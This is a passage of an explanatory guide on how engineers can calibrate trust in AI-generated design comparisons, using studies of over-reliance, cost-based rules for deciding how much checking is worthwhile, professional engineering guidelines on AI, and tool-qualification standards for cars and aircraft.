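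Explanations may work better when they point to something the reader can look up. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players formed teams with AI agents in trivia tournaments. On some questions, a team gave its own answer, then saw two AIs' answers, confidence and explanations before settling on a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. But players also favoured explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, and these features were not the best predictors of a right answer. For a design comparison, a useful explanation would name the line in the request log or the benchmark script behind a claim, but it helps only if the engineer opens the log or runs the script.

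### Adding a second model

A second model can review the first one's work for a few cents. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 as reviewers of 90 patches (small code changes) to Django, a framework for building websites. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, and could run its own tests.

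Raising Opus's effort from low to high reduced the share of wrong patches it accepted from 67% to 45%, the best result of any setting. Across all nine settings, the models rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones. If 10 patches in 100 were wrong, those rates would mean about four errors caught and eight good patches rejected, and someone would have to sort through all twelve objections. Reviews cost an average of 9 cents each with Opus and half a cent with Haiku.

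These errors were unusually hard to find because the researchers chose patches that had already passed tests. The labels are also open to dispute, since for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required what the failing test checked. Two of the authors work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses a model to review every code change. The low catch rate is still notable because the company has little reason to understate it.

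If the first model lacked a fact, the second will usually lack it too. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small tests in which AI reviewers looked for one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, even when the panel included four models from three families. One function used an interpolation method that broke a convention of its field, but the code didn't mention the convention. In all five runs of one test, the AI questioned something else and declared the implementation correct.

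A second AI's answer also changes how people treat the first. When both AIs in the trivia tournaments gave the same right answer, teams with a different answer switched to it 82% of the time. But when both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the rate at which teams gave up a correct answer rose from 1.7% to over 10%. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. An engineer with two models should therefore ask the second for specific objections and check those, instead of counting how many models agree.

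### Writing an answer first

O'Brien and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which making people work on a task before they saw the AI's answer reduced over-reliance but required more effort. The trivia teams in Gor and colleagues' study always answered first, and they kept 98% of their correct answers. That is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answers immediately.

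A written answer can itself become an anchor, as happened when one of the AIs confirmed a team's mistake. To reduce that risk, the engineer can write down both the answer and the evidence that would change it. This might take ten minutes for a choice between a hash table and a tree, but it could take days for a large system, where a rough estimate of the few quantities that matter may have to be enough.

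### Making checking cheaper

People can have a good reason to accept an answer that they could have improved on. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show that someone who weighs costs and benefits will accept the AI's answer if

P(AI) ≥ P(person) − λ ÷ (γ + β),

where P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, P(person) is the chance that the person is right after working it out, λ is the cost of working it out, γ is the gain from a right decision and β is the loss from a wrong one.

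For example, suppose an engineer who runs a timing test chooses correctly 95% of the time, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The test takes 4 hours, and the gain from a right choice plus the loss from a wrong one is worth 20 hours of work. The threshold for accepting the AI's answer is 0.95 − 4/20 = 0.75, so the engineer accepts it because 0.80 is higher. If a ready-made script cuts the test to one hour, the threshold rises to 0.90 and the engineer runs the test.

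Skipping the 4-hour test can be reasonable, because the test would improve the odds of choosing the right design by 15 points, which is worth only 3 hours. Holstein and colleagues call this a misalignment of incentives, and that description fits when the reviewer spends the hours and somebody else has to live with the wrong design.

This argument for easy checks is mainly theoretical, though O'Brien and colleagues also cite a study in which people relied on AI more when checking took more effort. Useful checks for engineers include a benchmark that runs with one command and a saved query that counts range requests. Somebody has to build and maintain these, but every later comparison can use them. A simple cue in the interface is not enough by itself. In another study that O'Brien and colleagues cite, highlighting code to which the model had assigned low probability did not change programmers'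 behaviour.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues also tested whether bonuses reduce over-reliance. They divided 180 people equally among three payment schemes and gave them five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. For each photograph, participants saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and either accepted the answer or classified the photograph themselves. The first group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The second earned 3 pence for every right answer, plus 3 more if they had classified the photograph themselves. The third also earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had classified it themselves, but only when the AI's confidence was low.

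| | No bonus | Bonus on every photograph | Bonus where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve it, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Right answers | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced reliance on the AI, but accuracy barely changed. Some participants admitted choosing to solve tasks only to collect the bonus, although others who gave the AI's answer may have reached it honestly. The targeted bonus did best on photographs that people usually classify better than the AI, where accuracy was 57% instead of 50%. It also increased mental workload.

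Holstein and colleagues report that the differences in accuracy were statistically significant. But the targeted bonus raised accuracy by only 0.09 standard deviations overall, which chance could normally produce easily in groups of 60, so the significance probably comes from how the analysis weighted participants. The fall in reliance is far too large to explain that way.

The bonuses rewarded correct independent answers, so the experiment did not test a reward for catching errors. Paying for every reported problem would probably produce many trivial reports. A team could instead plant a few known errors in comparisons and reward reviewers for finding them, which would also show what share of them reviewers catch. The team would have to remove the planted errors before anyone used the comparisons.

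### When the reviewer makes the result worse

Every group that Chen and colleagues tested did worse with the AI's help than the AI did alone. The tutors were right 70% of the time and the non-tutors 74% when they saw only the AI's verdict, compared with 80% for the AI alone. Out of 100 verdicts, the tutors would have wrongly overruled about 16 of the 80 right ones and caught about 7 of the 20 wrong ones. They caught more errors than the non-tutors did, but lost more by rejecting good advice.

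The tutors' results don't establish that experts in general should defer to AI. Without AI, the tutors were no better at this task than the non-tutors, so their experience gave them little basis for overruling it. The trivia players had more to contribute. Their first answers were right 43% of the time and a randomly chosen AI's 59%, but the teams' final answers were right 82% of the time. Always picking the better of the two AIs on each question would have given 78%. The tournament's question writers had looked for questions on which people and AIs have different strengths. An engineer who knows about the order numbers or the request log has a similar advantage on those points, but perhaps none on the growth rate of a standard algorithm.

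When an AI is usually right, a reviewer who overrules it can do more harm than good. If the AI is right 90 times in 100 and the reviewer catches 3 of the 10 errors, wrongly overruling more than 3 right answers causes more errors than the review prevents. This assumes that rejecting an answer means building the other design. Engineers can usually run a test first, so an unfounded doubt leads to an hour of extra work instead of a wrong decision. Doubt about an AI's claim is a good reason to check it, but not enough reason to do the opposite.

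### Is calibrated trust the right aim?

Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have applied trust calibration to problems it doesn't suit. They give the example of a hiker at a fork in the trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly recommends the shorter path. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust matched the AI's reliability in judging distance, but distance may have been the wrong question.

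They separate three levels of a decision: which option to choose, how to choose, and which goals and options to consider. Delegating to an AI is only one way to choose, along with others such as following a rule or taking small, cautious steps. The tests with praise and photographs both fixed the options in advance, so they reveal little about design work in which the options are still open. In the bicycle parking study, a pair could verify every statement in the model's draft and still miss a better architecture, and no measure of over-reliance would have recorded a mistake.

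This is a good objection to calibration as the only aim, and Benk and Sokol don't claim more than that. In their alternative, people and AI explore the uncertainty together, and we would judge the process instead of the outcome. As they partly acknowledge, this is difficult to accept, because it means calling the hiker's decision good despite the injury, which most people would find absurd. Unlike planting errors, it also gives a team no obvious way to tell whether its reviews are working.

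The objection also barely applies to questions of fact, such as whether a full scan finishes within 50 milliseconds. An engineer can use calibration for those questions and look for missing goals and options separately, preferably before a model has proposed any.

### A review order

The evidence supports reviewing a comparison in the following order, though these studies tested parts of it and not the whole sequence.

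1. **Write your own estimate before opening the reply.** Include the options, your choice, the facts behind it and what would change your mind. For the service with 10 million records, the note might read: "Tree, about 80% sure, because 2% of requests are range queries. I'd switch if a full scan took under 50 milliseconds and range queries were rarer than one in 110,000. Also consider a hash table with a sorted index."
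2. **Read the AI's claims before its recommendation.** Ask for them as a separate list, so that the verdict doesn't colour the reading. Mark where they differ from the note, and add any option or criterion that the note missed.
3. **Get evidence for the claims that would change the decision.** For the invented reply, that means counting the range queries in the log and leaving the lookup times unchecked.

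The third step applies to the engineer's claims as much as to the AI's. If range queries are described as rare in the AI's reply and listed as 2% in the engineer's note, the engineer's figure might come from an unusual month. If 2% appears in both, the engineer should still check the log when the choice depends on that number, because the model may have copied it from the prompt.

Keeping the note with the final decision gives the team a record of who was right when the engineer and the AI disagreed. After a few dozen comparisons, the team can see which kinds of claim its engineers usually judge better than the AI and which they usually overrule wrongly.

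## Deciding how much checking a decision needs

Counting the range queries in a request log takes an afternoon, but timing two data structures on real traffic can take a week. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of users' habits, 38% of participants said they always verify a model's output, 51% selectively and 11% never. A quarter described deciding by how serious an error would be. Seriousness is a sensible place to start, but the engineer also needs to consider how likely an error is and how likely the check is to find it.

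### The expected-cost rule

A check saves money only if the AI's comparison contains an error that would lead to the wrong design and the check finds it in time. On average, a check therefore pays when

p × d × L > C,

where p is the chance of a decision-changing error, d is the chance that the check finds such an error, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and C is the cost of the check.

Suppose the wrong design for a customer-facing service would cost $200,000 in outages and rework, there is a 10% chance of an error that would change the decision, and a benchmark would find 80% of such errors. The expected saving is 0.10 × 0.80 × $200,000 = $16,000, so a benchmark that costs $3,000 is worth running. It will find no such error 92% of the time, and a team that judges the benchmark by one result will probably think the money was wasted.

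For an internal script that the team could rewrite for $1,000, the same percentages give an expected saving of $80. Even two hours of checking would cost more than that, so the engineer should build the recommended version and change it if it works badly.

The engineer only needs to know whether p is above the break-even point, C ÷ (d × L), which is about 1.9% for the $3,000 benchmark.

Errors that can't change the decision don't count towards p. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models simulated decisions about when to test a partner's work. In one decision, a test cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models bought it. Across 32 scenarios in which testing was a mistake, the models bought 108 tests, and 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later choice. GPT-5.6 Sol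 made almost no mistakes on the benchmark overall.

When several checks are available, comparing each only with no check can mislead. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) uses a mathematical model of AI agents working in sequence to show that a stronger check is worth choosing only if the extra errors it finds save more than its extra cost. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a decision-changing error, and a $500 log count finds 60% of such errors while the $3,000 benchmark finds 80%. With $200,000 at stake, the benchmark saves an extra $4,000 on average for an extra $2,500, so it is the better choice. With $100,000 at stake, it saves only an extra $2,000, so the log count is better, even though the benchmark would still be better than no check.

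The work of checking also depends on the kind of claim. According to *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about regulated firms, an AI tool is worth using where checking its output takes much less work than producing it, but not where checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. By that standard, AI is more useful for working out growth rates than for setting priorities, which people have to do anyway.

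The simple rule also leaves out the burden of false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones when errors are rare. Suppose 1% of comparisons contain a decision-changing error, and a checker flags 80% of those and 10% of the sound ones. In 1,000 comparisons, it will on average raise 99 false alarms and 8 real ones. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for faulty citations, concludes that AI checking is worthwhile only in a narrow range of settings, mainly where errors are common or where people later filter out the false alarms.

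### Where the rule fails

**Unknown error rates.** If the error rate p is between 5% and 20%, the $3,000 benchmark is expected to save between $8,000 and $32,000, so it is worth running anywhere in that range. If p is between 0.5% and 5%, the expected saving is between $800 and $8,000, which could be less or more than the benchmark costs, so the rule can't settle whether to run it. Running it would also help estimate p for later decisions.

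**Rare catastrophic losses.** Suppose a mistake could cause a $1 billion disaster, and estimates of p run from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. A check that catches 80% of mistakes would then have an expected saving of anywhere from $80,000 to $80, so whether it is worth doing depends on which estimate is used. Testing rarely narrows the range enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 tests without a harmful output lower the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by only 23%. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a team would need about three billion runs without a failure to show by sampling alone that a program fails less than once in a billion runs.

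Proof can greatly reduce the number of test runs needed. If a proof covers all but a millionth of the program's uses, the failure rate within that millionth only has to be below one in 1,000. About 3,000 runs without a failure, drawn from those uses, would show that it is. Engineers can't test a bridge design thousands of times, so they have to rely on physical tests, safety margins and independent analysis.

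The rule compares costs for whoever pays for the check, but if a footbridge collapses, most of the loss falls on people who did not accept the risk, had no say in the design and gained nothing from a cheaper analysis. Adding their injuries to L helps, but a large enough saving could still outweigh them. It is better to make the safety limit a mandatory criterion and then look for the cheapest check that can show the design meets it. The engineer may also have legal and professional duties that apply whatever the expected saving.

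**Errors shared by the AI and the check.** A team that measures d on planted errors may find that the check misses the errors the AI really makes. This is most likely when the check is another model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies.

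In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed eight AI judges' verdicts on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of the answers were accepted by at least six judges. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of one raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. Extra judgements sometimes help, though: on difficult science questions, using nine cut that share by a quarter. These were older models, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge. A model reviewing its own work may be worse still. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that, in tests on medical images, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it, even though nothing identified it as theirs.

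Suppose the $3,000 check finds 80% of independent errors and none of the shared ones. If half of the AI's errors are shared, the check finds 40% of all errors (d = 40%), and the expected saving falls from $16,000 to $8,000. If 90% are shared, the saving is $1,600, which is less than the check costs. A count from the request log has far less in common with the AI's reasoning than a second model's opinion does.

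### Building a track record

A team can estimate p, the rate of decision-changing errors, by checking a random sample of the AI's comparisons. The chance of seeing no such errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the team finds none, it can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p for which that chance is below 5%.

| Cases checked, all error-free | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
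| 59 | 5% |
| 159 | 1.9% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same limits. You can still show a low error rate after finding an error, but you have to check more cases. According to a table in *CORE-RL* (2026), showing a rate below 5% at the looser standard of 90% confidence takes 45 cases with no errors, 77 with one, 105 with two or 132 with three.

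For the $3,000 benchmark, with its break-even point of 1.9%, a cautious team would keep checking until it had 159 clean cases. The expected-cost rule requires fewer because it uses the average of the plausible error rates rather than the highest. If the team starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the average after n clean cases is 1 ÷ (n + 2), which falls below the break-even point after 52 cases. Waiting for 159 makes more sense when a mistake would be hard to recover from.

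A limit on the failure rate calculated from test cases holds only if the cases are independent. In *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), AI models translated written descriptions into SysML v2, a language for describing engineered systems, and revised their output after error messages from a checker. All 604 cases eventually passed, and the paper concludes that the failure rate is below about 0.5% at 95% confidence. But the test used four AI models, and 604 is four times 151. If each of 151 descriptions went to all four models, treating each description as one case would raise the limit to about 2%. The checker also tested only whether the output followed certain rules, so valid SysML v2 output describing the wrong system would pass.

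Cases also have to resemble future use, which Kaur lists as a separate requirement from sample size. A perfect record on textbook data structures is weak evidence about a rarely used one. The same applies to different kinds of claim. If 280 of 299 error-free cases are growth rates and 19 are workload assumptions, those 19 cases can't rule out a 14% error rate on workload assumptions.

A team that makes two comparisons a week would need almost three years to collect 299, and would almost certainly have changed models by then.

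### Testing again after a change

A newer model can do worse than its predecessor at a particular job. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked successive models to grade how well a passage answered a search query. With one unchanged prompt, the share of grades that exactly matched human grades fell from 55.8% with GPT-4o Mini to 35.6% with GPT-5 Mini. With a different prompt, the same upgrade raised the share from 39.0% to 45.1%, so a track record applies to a particular combination of model and prompt.

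A new version of a model can score better on average and still fail at tasks the old version handled correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open models on a set of 164 programming problems. In each update they analysed, the newer version failed between 10 and 17 problems that the older one had solved. One problem asks for the number of collisions when n cars drive towards n others. Qwen2.5 correctly answered n², but Qwen3 answered n(n − 1)/2. No single warning sign, including the model's confidence, worked best at predicting such failures across tasks and updates.

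After a model upgrade, the same checks may also catch a smaller share of mistakes. Iyengar found that a standard set of programming tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but they may be harder to catch, so the team has to measure both p and d again.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) recommends running each test case three to five times and passing it only if every run succeeds. This is demanding, since a model that is right in 95% of independent runs will pass five in a row only 77% of the time. The paper also recommends reporting results separately for each type of task and comparing the old and new versions case by case. Suppose the old version gets 85 of 100 cases right and the new one gets 88, having fixed 9 and broken 6. If the versions were equally good, a split at least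 that uneven would occur about 61% of the time, so the three extra correct cases are little evidence of improvement.

Old cases are useful for catching mistakes that come back. But if the team rewrote its prompt to fix those cases, good results on them will overstate how well the tool does on others. The new track record should start with cases nobody used while making the change.

### A risk framework for systems engineering

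Many teams have to decide how to use a model before they have any track record with it. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying each use by how independently the model works and how much harm a wrong output could do.

1. **Set the autonomy level.** At level 0 (assisted), the model improves what the user supplies. At level 1 (guided), it proposes ideas and a person approves each action. At level 2 (supervised), it does the task while a person monitors it. At level 3 (fully automated), people use the output without reviewing it.
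2. **Set the impact level.** Impact is low if mistakes have minimal or reversible effects. It is medium if mistakes can carry over into later work and affect cost, performance, safety or quality. It is high if the output directly shapes the system or involves sensitive data, so that a failure could be severe.
3. **Combine the two into a risk class,** which rises with either one.
4. **Apply the controls for that class.**

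| Risk class | Typical use | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Help with documentation or looking things up | Normal quality management, with a person checking plausibility |
| Low | Summaries, consistency checks, help with design reviews | Continuous monitoring and explanations of the output |
| Medium | Generating requirements, design proposals or test cases | Validation before deployment, and a person who confirms that the output is correct and traceable |
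| High | Output that directly affects control logic or safety | Comprehensive validation, a fallback, human oversight and a structured assurance process |

If a model recommends a hash table or a balanced search tree for the service with 10 million records, and the engineer decides, the autonomy level is 1. A wrong choice would affect cost and performance later, so the impact is medium. Otten and colleagues assign the same two levels to a tool that suggests better wording for requirements, and they class it as low risk. If a coding agent chose and built the structure under supervision, the risk would probably rise to medium. If the agent also deployed it without review, and dispatchers used the records to direct ambulances, the risk would be high.

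Classifying the choice takes a few minutes and needs no error rate, but the result depends heavily on how well the reviewer catches errors. Otten and colleagues expect a user who approves every change to notice problems immediately, but the tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment missed most of the AI's wrong verdicts. The matrix also leaves out how often a team uses the model, so one comparison a year gets the same class as a thousand. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet measure how mature an application is, though a track record would provide part of that measure.

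### Measuring trust during the work

Some researchers want software to detect misplaced trust as it happens. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built an experimental chatbot that calculates

gap = H − M,

where H estimates the person's trust and M estimates how trustworthy the system is, both from 0 to 1. H depends mostly on whether the person accepts the answers, and partly on their ratings. A gap above a set threshold, between 0.06 and 0.08 depending on the task, counts as over-trust, and a gap equally far below zero counts as under-trust.

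Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks while a hidden researcher added flaws to some of its answers. In one legal session, a flaw lowered the chatbot's trustworthiness score (M) to 0.492, while the user's trust score (H) stayed at 0.876. The chatbot's standard response to over-trust was to warn the user to verify the output carefully. The user's trust score didn't change on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where this warning appeared alone.

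Several design choices also failed. M started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, which was higher than anyone's initial trust, so the program classed all 15 people as under-trusting before they had asked anything. Ding and colleagues gave legal tasks the lowest threshold so they would trigger the most interventions, but they triggered the fewest because the gaps were smaller. The program was also designed to respond to over-trust with explanations. Explanations that added background narrowed the gap in only one of four cases, while corrections narrowed it in all six. Part of that difference comes from the arithmetic, because a correction raises M whatever the person thinks.

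The larger problem is that a researcher derived M from judgements about events rather than from measured accuracy. A single gap also can't show which claim a person trusts too much. An engineer who trusts a guessed latency too much and a correct growth rate too little could have a gap of zero.

Review time is easier to record. Melo (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering*, proposes measuring the time and effort a developer needs to reach an informed decision about an AI's suggestion. Melo hasn't tested the measure and warns against simply trying to reduce it. A quick approval might mean over-trust or a well-explained, low-risk change, and a long review might mean care or a confusing explanation. Melo therefore recommends considering review times alongside outcomes. Even then, the total time doesn't show what was checked, since an engineer could spend an hour on lookup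 times and never open the request log.

### From low stakes to high

The table combines the expected-cost rule with the idea of limiting a model's autonomy as the possible harm grows. The dollar limits are illustrative, and each team should set its own. A decision that is hard to reverse belongs at least one row further down.

| Stakes | Permitted use of AI | Minimum evidence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
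| Low: under $1,000 to undo, and no effect outside the team | Recommend a design and build it | The normal tests pass | The engineer doing the work |
| Moderate: up to $20,000, or a brief disruption for users | Compare designs and draft the chosen one | A check of every claim that could reverse the ranking, such as a count from the log | The responsible engineer |
| High: more than $20,000, or a serious outage | Suggest alternatives, risks and tests | Measurements on a realistic workload that the AI didn't choose, and a review by someone who wrote down their own answer first | The responsible engineer, after consulting the people who run and use the system |
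| Very high: possible injury, death or irreversible damage | Suggest alternatives and hazards for people to investigate | An analysis that would stand without the AI's output, supported by physical tests or proof where possible | The responsible engineer, with independent safety approval and a hearing for the people exposed to the risk |

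## Rules organisations set for AI in engineering work

A team can set its own limits on AI, but an engineer who signs the drawings for a bridge may also answer to a licensing body. Several engineering bodies have published documents on AI since late 2024. These bodies agree that a human engineer stays responsible, but differ on what the engineer must check, record and tell the client, and on the possible consequences of ignoring the documents. Most software engineers are not licensed, so companies and open-source projects write their own rules, which vary much more.

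### Binding duties and advice

In British Columbia, the binding duties come from bylaws that apply to all engineering work. The bylaws require a documented risk assessment, documented checks, direct supervision of delegated work and, for anything high-risk, an independent review by another professional. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's advisory *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) suggests ways to meet these duties when using AI, such as noting the tool's version and running a range of test cases. Ontario's regulator has adopted the advisory as a guideline, to be read alongside Ontario's own statutes.

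PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, is stricter. Much of it uses the word "must", and an engineer who doesn't follow it could face discipline. If someone complains about AI-assisted work, a committee will look at the engineer's evidence that they checked it. The courts, not the regulator, decide who pays for any damage.

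Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, has published only advice. Its *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (Cortis, Edman and colleagues) recommends matching the amount of checking to the risk.

| | British Columbia | Newfoundland and Labrador | Engineers Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Advice on meeting binding bylaws | Guideline, with possible discipline for a breach | Advice |
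| Responsibility | Stays with the engineer | Stays with the engineer, who can't blame the software in a disciplinary case | Personal, with no delegation to a tool |
| Checking | Documented checks, and independent review of high-risk work | Independent verification of AI output | Basic review, expert review or formal verification, depending on risk |
| Competence | No use of AI by anyone unable to identify its risks | Reading the tool's documentation, judging its fit, and training if necessary | A working understanding of the tool's limits |
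| Disclosure | No explicit duty, but engineers should consider telling the client about risks | Required where AI materially influences the work | No specific duty to tell clients |
| Records | Kept for at least 10 years | Tool, version, role of the AI, validation steps and sources | Links from AI output to data, calculations and standards |

Two national organisations have taken broader positions. Engineers Canada's *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science* holds that a licensed engineer must do any engineering work that uses AI as a tool, and has an ethical responsibility to verify the output. It adds that nobody can rely on engineering output from a future human-level AI working alone, because the work needs a licensed human. This argument is about who may practise engineering, so it would apply even if the AI never made a mistake. The US National Society of Professional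 Engineers (NSPE) focuses mainly on people who build or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety, and wants them to meet the standards of professional licensure. It offers little guidance to engineers who use a chatbot to compare designs.

### What the checking rules leave open

PEGNL requires different evidence for different tools. An engineer who uses an in-house model has to show where its data came from, how the data and outputs were verified, and how a qualified professional reviewed the results. With a commercial language model, whose training data is usually secret, the engineer has to show that the vendor is reputable, that the tool suits the task, and that any documents it retrieved are of good quality. Closer human review is supposed to make up for what the vendor doesn't disclose.

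Requiring a reputable vendor is a reasonable minimum, but the vendor's reputation is very weak evidence that a particular comparison is right. An engineer can't learn how many of the service's requests are range queries by researching the vendor. The guideline's requirement for independent verification is more useful, but it allows either traditional methods or "professional judgment", so an engineer could read a latency figure, find it plausible and claim to have verified it. A stronger rule would specify the evidence needed for each kind of claim.

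PEGNL also lists compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 among the minimum steps for verifying a tool. That standard describes how an organisation should manage AI, so complying with it can't show that a tool's answers are correct. Engineers and Geoscientists BC says only that firms may find the standard useful.

The British Columbia advisory tells engineers to use AI output in projects that could harm people or the environment only if they understand the "underlying processes and reasoning" that produced it. Nobody can fully trace how a large language model arrives at a sentence, so a strict reading would rule these models out of those projects. On a looser reading, the engineer has to understand the argument for the answer. An engineer can do that for a growth rate that comes with a derivation, or for a beam calculation that can be repeated by hand.

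The advisory also divides AI into a static type, which stays fixed after training and gives identical outputs for identical inputs, and a dynamic type, which keeps learning. A commercial chatbot fits neither description well. Its parameters may be fixed, but it usually chooses words partly at random, and the vendor can replace the model overnight. The advisory acknowledges elsewhere that identical inputs can give different outputs and that a new version can change the results. Because records must be kept for ten years, an engineer should assume the model will not last that long and save the prompt and the full reply along with the model's name.

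Engineers Europe's tiers are also ambiguous. Cortis and colleagues class "supporting preliminary analysis" as medium risk and anything that influences design decisions as high risk. A trade-off analysis does both, so it could fall in either tier. If the choice between a hash table and a tree is high risk, it needs formal verification and an independent review, which seems excessive for an internal tool that the team could rewrite in a day. Under Otten and colleagues' matrix, the same comparison would be low risk. A firm that adopts the tiers should therefore list examples of its own work for each tier.

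### What firms expect to answer for

*Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) draws on interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, public clients, licensing bodies, software vendors, consultancies, and legal and insurance practices. It was published by the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies, a trade association for engineering firms. Most interviewees acknowledged that AI invents facts, but few saw this as the profession's biggest problem. They were more worried about firms that let unchecked AI output influence a design.

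The lawyers and insurers similarly thought that a wrong AI answer becomes a legal problem when it affects an engineering decision without proper review. Several participants expected firms to need better records of how engineers reached their decisions, including which AI assumptions they accepted or rejected, though not of every exchange with a chatbot. Licensing officials stressed "responsible charge", the US term for an engineer's active control over the work, which an engineer who first sees a design on the day of signing doesn't have.

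Clients were less interested in disclosure than one would expect from the Newfoundland and Labrador guideline. One public infrastructure owner said, "I care whether the answer is right." But some owners have started to add AI clauses to their contracts that cover disclosure, confidentiality, or approval before use. An engineer in British Columbia may therefore have a contractual duty to disclose even though the regulator doesn't impose one.

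Some participants also thought a court might one day ask why a firm had *not* used AI to review a design. If AI checking becomes normal practice, a blanket ban could itself look careless.

The institute chose its participants for their experience and doesn't claim that their views represent the whole profession. Some had a commercial interest, such as the vendors and consultants who argued that firms worry too much about choosing the right model and too little about organising their data. The report's AI statement shows how little a disclosure may reveal. It lists qualitative analysis, organisation of findings and drafting as tasks that AI supported, and assigns all judgment to the author. Readers can't tell which findings the AI helped to identify, or how anyone checked them against the interviews.

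### Tool qualification in cars and aircraft

Makers of safety-critical products had to decide when to trust software tools long before language models existed. A compiler that mistranslates one line can put a fault into a brake controller even if the programmer's code is correct. Tool qualification is the process of gathering enough evidence to justify relying on a tool for a stated purpose.

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, bases the required evidence on two judgments about each use of a tool. Tool impact (TI) is TI2 if a malfunction can introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one there, and TI1 if it can't. Tool error detection (TD) is TD1 if there is high confidence that the development process will prevent or catch the tool's errors, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 otherwise. Together they give a tool confidence level (TCL). Despite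 the name, a higher level means a greater need for evidence.

| | TD1: high confidence of detection | TD2: medium | TD3: anything less |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1: errors can't affect safety | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2: errors could affect safety | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

At TCL1, the tool needs no qualification. At the other two levels, the manufacturer can qualify the tool through a record of past use, an assessment of how the vendor developed it, validation tests, or development to a safety standard. For TCL3 tools used on the most safety-critical functions, the standard highly recommends validation tests and development to a safety standard, and recommends the other two methods less strongly.

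Suppose a model proposes how often each task in a brake controller should run. A bad schedule could delay braking, so the impact is TI2. If a trusted timing analysis checks every proposed schedule for missed deadlines, the manufacturer can argue for TD1, and the model needs no qualification for this use. If the only check is an engineer reading the schedule, TD1 is hard to defend because reviewers missed many AI errors in experiments.

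Aviation starts from a slightly different question. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. DO-330, a companion document from 2011, describes how to qualify it, at five levels of rigour. The level depends on how critical the software is and on how the tool could cause harm:

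- A tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software can insert an error. It needs TQL-1, the strictest level, for the most critical software, and TQL-4 for the least critical software that the scheme covers.
- A checking tool can miss an error. If its results also justify dropping some other check or development step, it needs TQL-4 for the two most critical classes of software and TQL-5 for the rest.
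- A checking tool that replaces nothing beyond the check it automates needs only TQL-5.

An aircraft maker can use an unqualified model to suggest designs if the chosen design then goes through every required review and test, but it must qualify the model before using the model's output in place of a design review.

### Tools that vary and tools that change

A language model makes qualification difficult in two ways. Its output can vary from run to run, and its vendor can update it.

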